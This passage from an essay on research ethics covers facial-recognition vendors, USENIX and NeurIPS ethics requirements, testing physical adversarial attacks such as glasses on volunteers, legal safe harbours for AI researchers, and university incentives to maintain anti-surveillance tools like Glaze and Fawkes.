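Most of the people who decide where a recognition system is used work for companies that sell such systems. Albert and colleagues based their recommendations to vendors on attempts to control the trade in commercial spyware, which governments have used against activists and journalists. They say vendors should commit to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, investigate how customers will use a system, and refuse to sell to governments with poor human rights records. They also say vendors should refuse to harden a system against people resisting abuse, such as protesters evading an authoritarian government's cameras.

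Researchers have proposed systems that record how customers use them, log the attacks against them, and shut down when they detect misuse. Engineers should ask where a product will be used before they secure it.

Refusing to harden a system is the most useful of these ideas because the vendor controls that decision. A customer needs help to adapt a recogniser to new kinds of disguise, and the vendor can decline to provide it. Recording attacks could backfire, because a log of attempts to evade a police camera is also a list of people who tried to hide from the police, and the police might hold that log. Automatic shutdown could be removed by a customer who has the program's source code. None of these ideas applies to free toolkits that anyone can download, because the supplier has no customer to investigate.

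Albert and colleagues admit that voluntary measures have done little to stop determined governments from using spyware. Such measures might still restrain companies that also sell to other kinds of customers and don't want to lose them.

### What conferences require

Conferences can require researchers to address their work's effects on the public before publishing it. The strictest rules in security research came from USENIX Security, one of the field's four leading conferences, and the organisers have already relaxed them. For 2025, USENIX told authors to consider ethics thoroughly but did not require them to follow its guidelines exactly. It also required an ethics section in every paper, which surprised many authors. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, write that this rule led to a rejection rate of over 20 per cent in the first round, mainly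 because papers lacked the section.

For 2026, USENIX asked authors for up to a page identifying everyone the research or its publication might affect, describing the possible harms and explaining the decision to go ahead. The guidelines count violating someone's rights as a harm even if it causes no tangible damage. They tell authors that approval from a university ethics board is not enough, and that sometimes the right decision is not to do the research or not to publish it. They also say that researchers who foresee harm, proceed anyway and then write about how others could avoid it have acted unethically.

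One case supports the warning about ethics boards. Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted faulty code to the developers of Linux, a free operating system, to see whether they would notice. Kohno and colleagues point out that neither the researchers nor their ethics board recognized this as an experiment on people. The developers objected, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics section but no longer requires one. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and can reject it on those grounds. The organisers expect most established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis and want to save the effort for work with new or substantial risks. The conference was due to send its first rejections under these rules on 6 October 2026 and the remaining decisions of that round on 3 December, so it is too early to judge how well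 the rules work.

Making the section optional should save a lot of routine writing, but authors may skip it in the cases that matter here. Improving a face recogniser on covered faces is an established kind of research, so the researchers may see nothing to discuss. An optional section does little for authors who do not realise what their work implies, which *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests is often why they treat ethics inadequately.

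The conference's rules on sharing code raise a similar problem. Authors must normally release what others need to check their results, but USENIX accepts exceptions, for example to prevent attackers from misusing the material or to protect people who took part in a study. Neither example covers protesters whom a system for recognising covered faces could identify. The list is only illustrative, so researchers who built such a system could still ask to withhold their trained model, but they would have to think of the reason themselves.

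NeurIPS asks for less than USENIX because it lets researchers who present general methods answer "not applicable" to its question about effects on society. USENIX's 2026 guidelines did not offer that option. They gave anonymity software as an example of a tool that can protect people under repressive governments, expose them to suspicion and help criminals.

Most evidence about the effect of these rules concerns what authors write. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the security and privacy community and examined 99 calls for papers from the four leading conferences. They found that the community was becoming more aware of ethics, but that few researchers had any training in it and that requirements differed between conferences and from year to year. Several interviewees feared that too many rules would lead authors merely to comply, for example by asking a chatbot to write the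 ethics section. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common that is. A more useful study would look for projects that researchers changed or abandoned because of the rules, which cannot be identified from published papers.

### Tests with people

Research on attacks in the physical world can harm the people it is meant to help if researchers don't test the attacks properly. *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, which Kendra Albert and four others published in 2020, reviewed such attacks on computer-vision systems. Many of the papers described their attacks as working in the "real world", but the review found that the physical tests were minimal and often seemed to be an afterthought, and that the papers gave little information about who took part. It treats the lack of representative tests as a matter of ethics and safety as well as science.

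"Accessorize to a Crime" tested its adversarial glasses on three members of the research team. That was enough to show that the attack was possible. But a protester who relied on the glasses could be arrested if they failed, so she would need to know whether they worked on her face, with her skin colour, in poor light and while she was moving.

Better tests may also put volunteers at risk, especially the people most likely to need the glasses, since a study's records could reveal who wants to avoid the police. Under the principle of justice in *The Menlo Report*, researchers should distribute burdens fairly, which counts against recruiting only from groups that are already under surveillance. A team could pay a varied group of volunteers, test with its own cameras and delete the pictures afterwards. It could also publish separate results for different groups, so that people could see whether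 anyone like them had taken part.

Tests in public places also involve people who never volunteered. A researcher who puts a sticker on a real stop sign endangers drivers who pass it, so such a test should be done on a closed road. USENIX expects similar care from authors who experiment on live online services. They have to consider the negative effects on the provider and other users, and look for a safer way to learn the same thing. If they deceive participants, they should normally explain why afterwards.

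### Legal risks and safe harbours

A researcher may conclude that a test is justified and still be sued for it. The risk is greatest for people who test a system against its operator's wishes, for example to find out whether a lender's model discriminates.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to computers without authorisation. A federal court in Washington ruled in 2020 that researchers who planned to test job websites for discrimination with fake accounts would not commit a crime under this law just by breaking the sites' terms. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute security research done in good faith. The policy does not prevent a company from suing, and it is written for security research, so it may not cover someone who looks for racial bias.

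Copyright law creates two risks for researchers. The first comes from bypassing technical locks on protected works, including software, which American law forbids except for good-faith security research. In October 2024 the government declined to add an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from the ban on breaking locks. The second risk comes from copying works, as researchers must when they imitate artists to test a cloak. The European Union lets research organisations copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them. American researchers usually have to ask the artists first or rely on fair use, which courts decide case by case.

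Contracts are probably the most common obstacle, because a company can enforce its terms without going to court. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who were studying its political advertising. USENIX does not forbid authors from breaking terms of service, but expects them to have assessed the risk and concluded that doing so was appropriate.

Legal threats can delay a publication for years even if the researchers eventually succeed. Kohno and colleagues mention a lawsuit that kept a paper out of USENIX Security in 2013 and delayed its publication until 2015. One of their hypothetical cases involves a doctoral student who cannot graduate, and may lose a job offer, if a company sues over the last part of the thesis. A professor with a permanent post can wait much longer, so the student should have a real say in whether to take the risk.

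In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre proposed a safe harbour to protect people who test AI systems and keep to agreed rules. Companies would promise not to sue them or close their accounts for research in good faith. The second promise matters because researchers cannot do the tests without an account.

By early 2026 there had been some progress towards protecting researchers, but there was still no general protection. In January HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise for AI research that its customers can adopt. A month earlier, Portugal had changed its law so that people who find and report security flaws in the public interest are not punished if they meet strict conditions. A voluntary promise protects researchers only from the companies that make it, and companies with something to hide are unlikely to make one.

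Protections of this kind also tend to assume that the operator will want to fix the problem. They usually require the researcher to report a flaw to the operator and give it time to respond. This suits a case like a bank's leaking database, but it suits someone helping protesters much less, because the "flaw" in a police recognition system may be that some people can still avoid it.

### What universities can do

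Universities are well placed to do work that nobody will pay for. A company that sells image generators has no reason to help an artist stop them from learning her style, and she may not be able to pay anyone else to do it. A university laboratory answered the illustrator who asked about protecting her art. Rogaway observes that scientists mostly need money and skill and seldom have to use their academic freedom, but that research against surveillance is an exception because powerful institutions may not want it to succeed.

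Company employees also have some influence. In 2018, Google's staff pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a military AI programme, but such resistance seems to have weakened in recent years (Reis, 2025, *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*). Employees who want to build a tool against their employer's product would have to do so elsewhere. The people affected by a system know best what it does to them, but they rarely have the computing power or expertise to analyse it.

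Universities can bring these groups together before the important decisions are made. Kohno and colleagues describe emancipatory ethics, an approach in which people with less power help decide what is right or even lead the discussion. In the case of the stolen job applications, the researchers could ask representatives of the applicants to make the decision. A team working on covered faces could ask people who attend protests and people who wear veils whether it should pursue the project at all. They might disagree with one another, but the team would learn about harms its members had never experienced.

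Independent testing is another strength. Academics can build careers by finding weaknesses in one another's tools, while a company can keep quiet about those it finds in its own products. The university teams that broke Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade gave users evidence of how well the tools work, which download counts don't measure.

The same careers discourage researchers from maintaining their tools. Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013), in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, list the pressures on researchers to publish quickly, win permanent posts and deliver what they promised to funders. Researchers can publish a conference paper about a new cloak, but usually not about making last year's cloak work on a new computer or answering messages from worried artists. The student who wrote the program leaves after a few years, while the pictures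 it protected stay online. Rogaway advises researchers to write fewer papers and make them matter more, but a student looking for a first job would take a large risk by doing so if others did not.

Funding can subtly influence what researchers choose to study. Rogaway recounts that in 1996 the National Security Agency tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding him, but the official in charge refused and told him about it. Few funders need to be so direct, since researchers can guess what will please them. Researchers may depend even more on AI companies than on grants, because a company can also provide or withdraw the computers and model access that a project needs. A laboratory that relies on a company's free computing time has a reason to attack a different company's product.

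Rogaway advises academics to think very carefully before taking military money. But a DARPA programme helped to pay for Glaze, and Rogaway acknowledges that American military agencies and the State Department have funded Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website. The conditions attached to the money seem more important than its source. Researchers should be able to choose the problem, publish an unwelcome result and continue if the funder loses interest.

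Some of these incentives would be fairly cheap to change. Funders of a tool for public use could also pay for several years of maintenance and for a separate group to attack the tool before its release, while few people rely on it. Universities could count maintenance work when they decide on promotions. A laboratory that cannot get such support can at least tell users how long it expects to maintain the tool and warn them when it stops.
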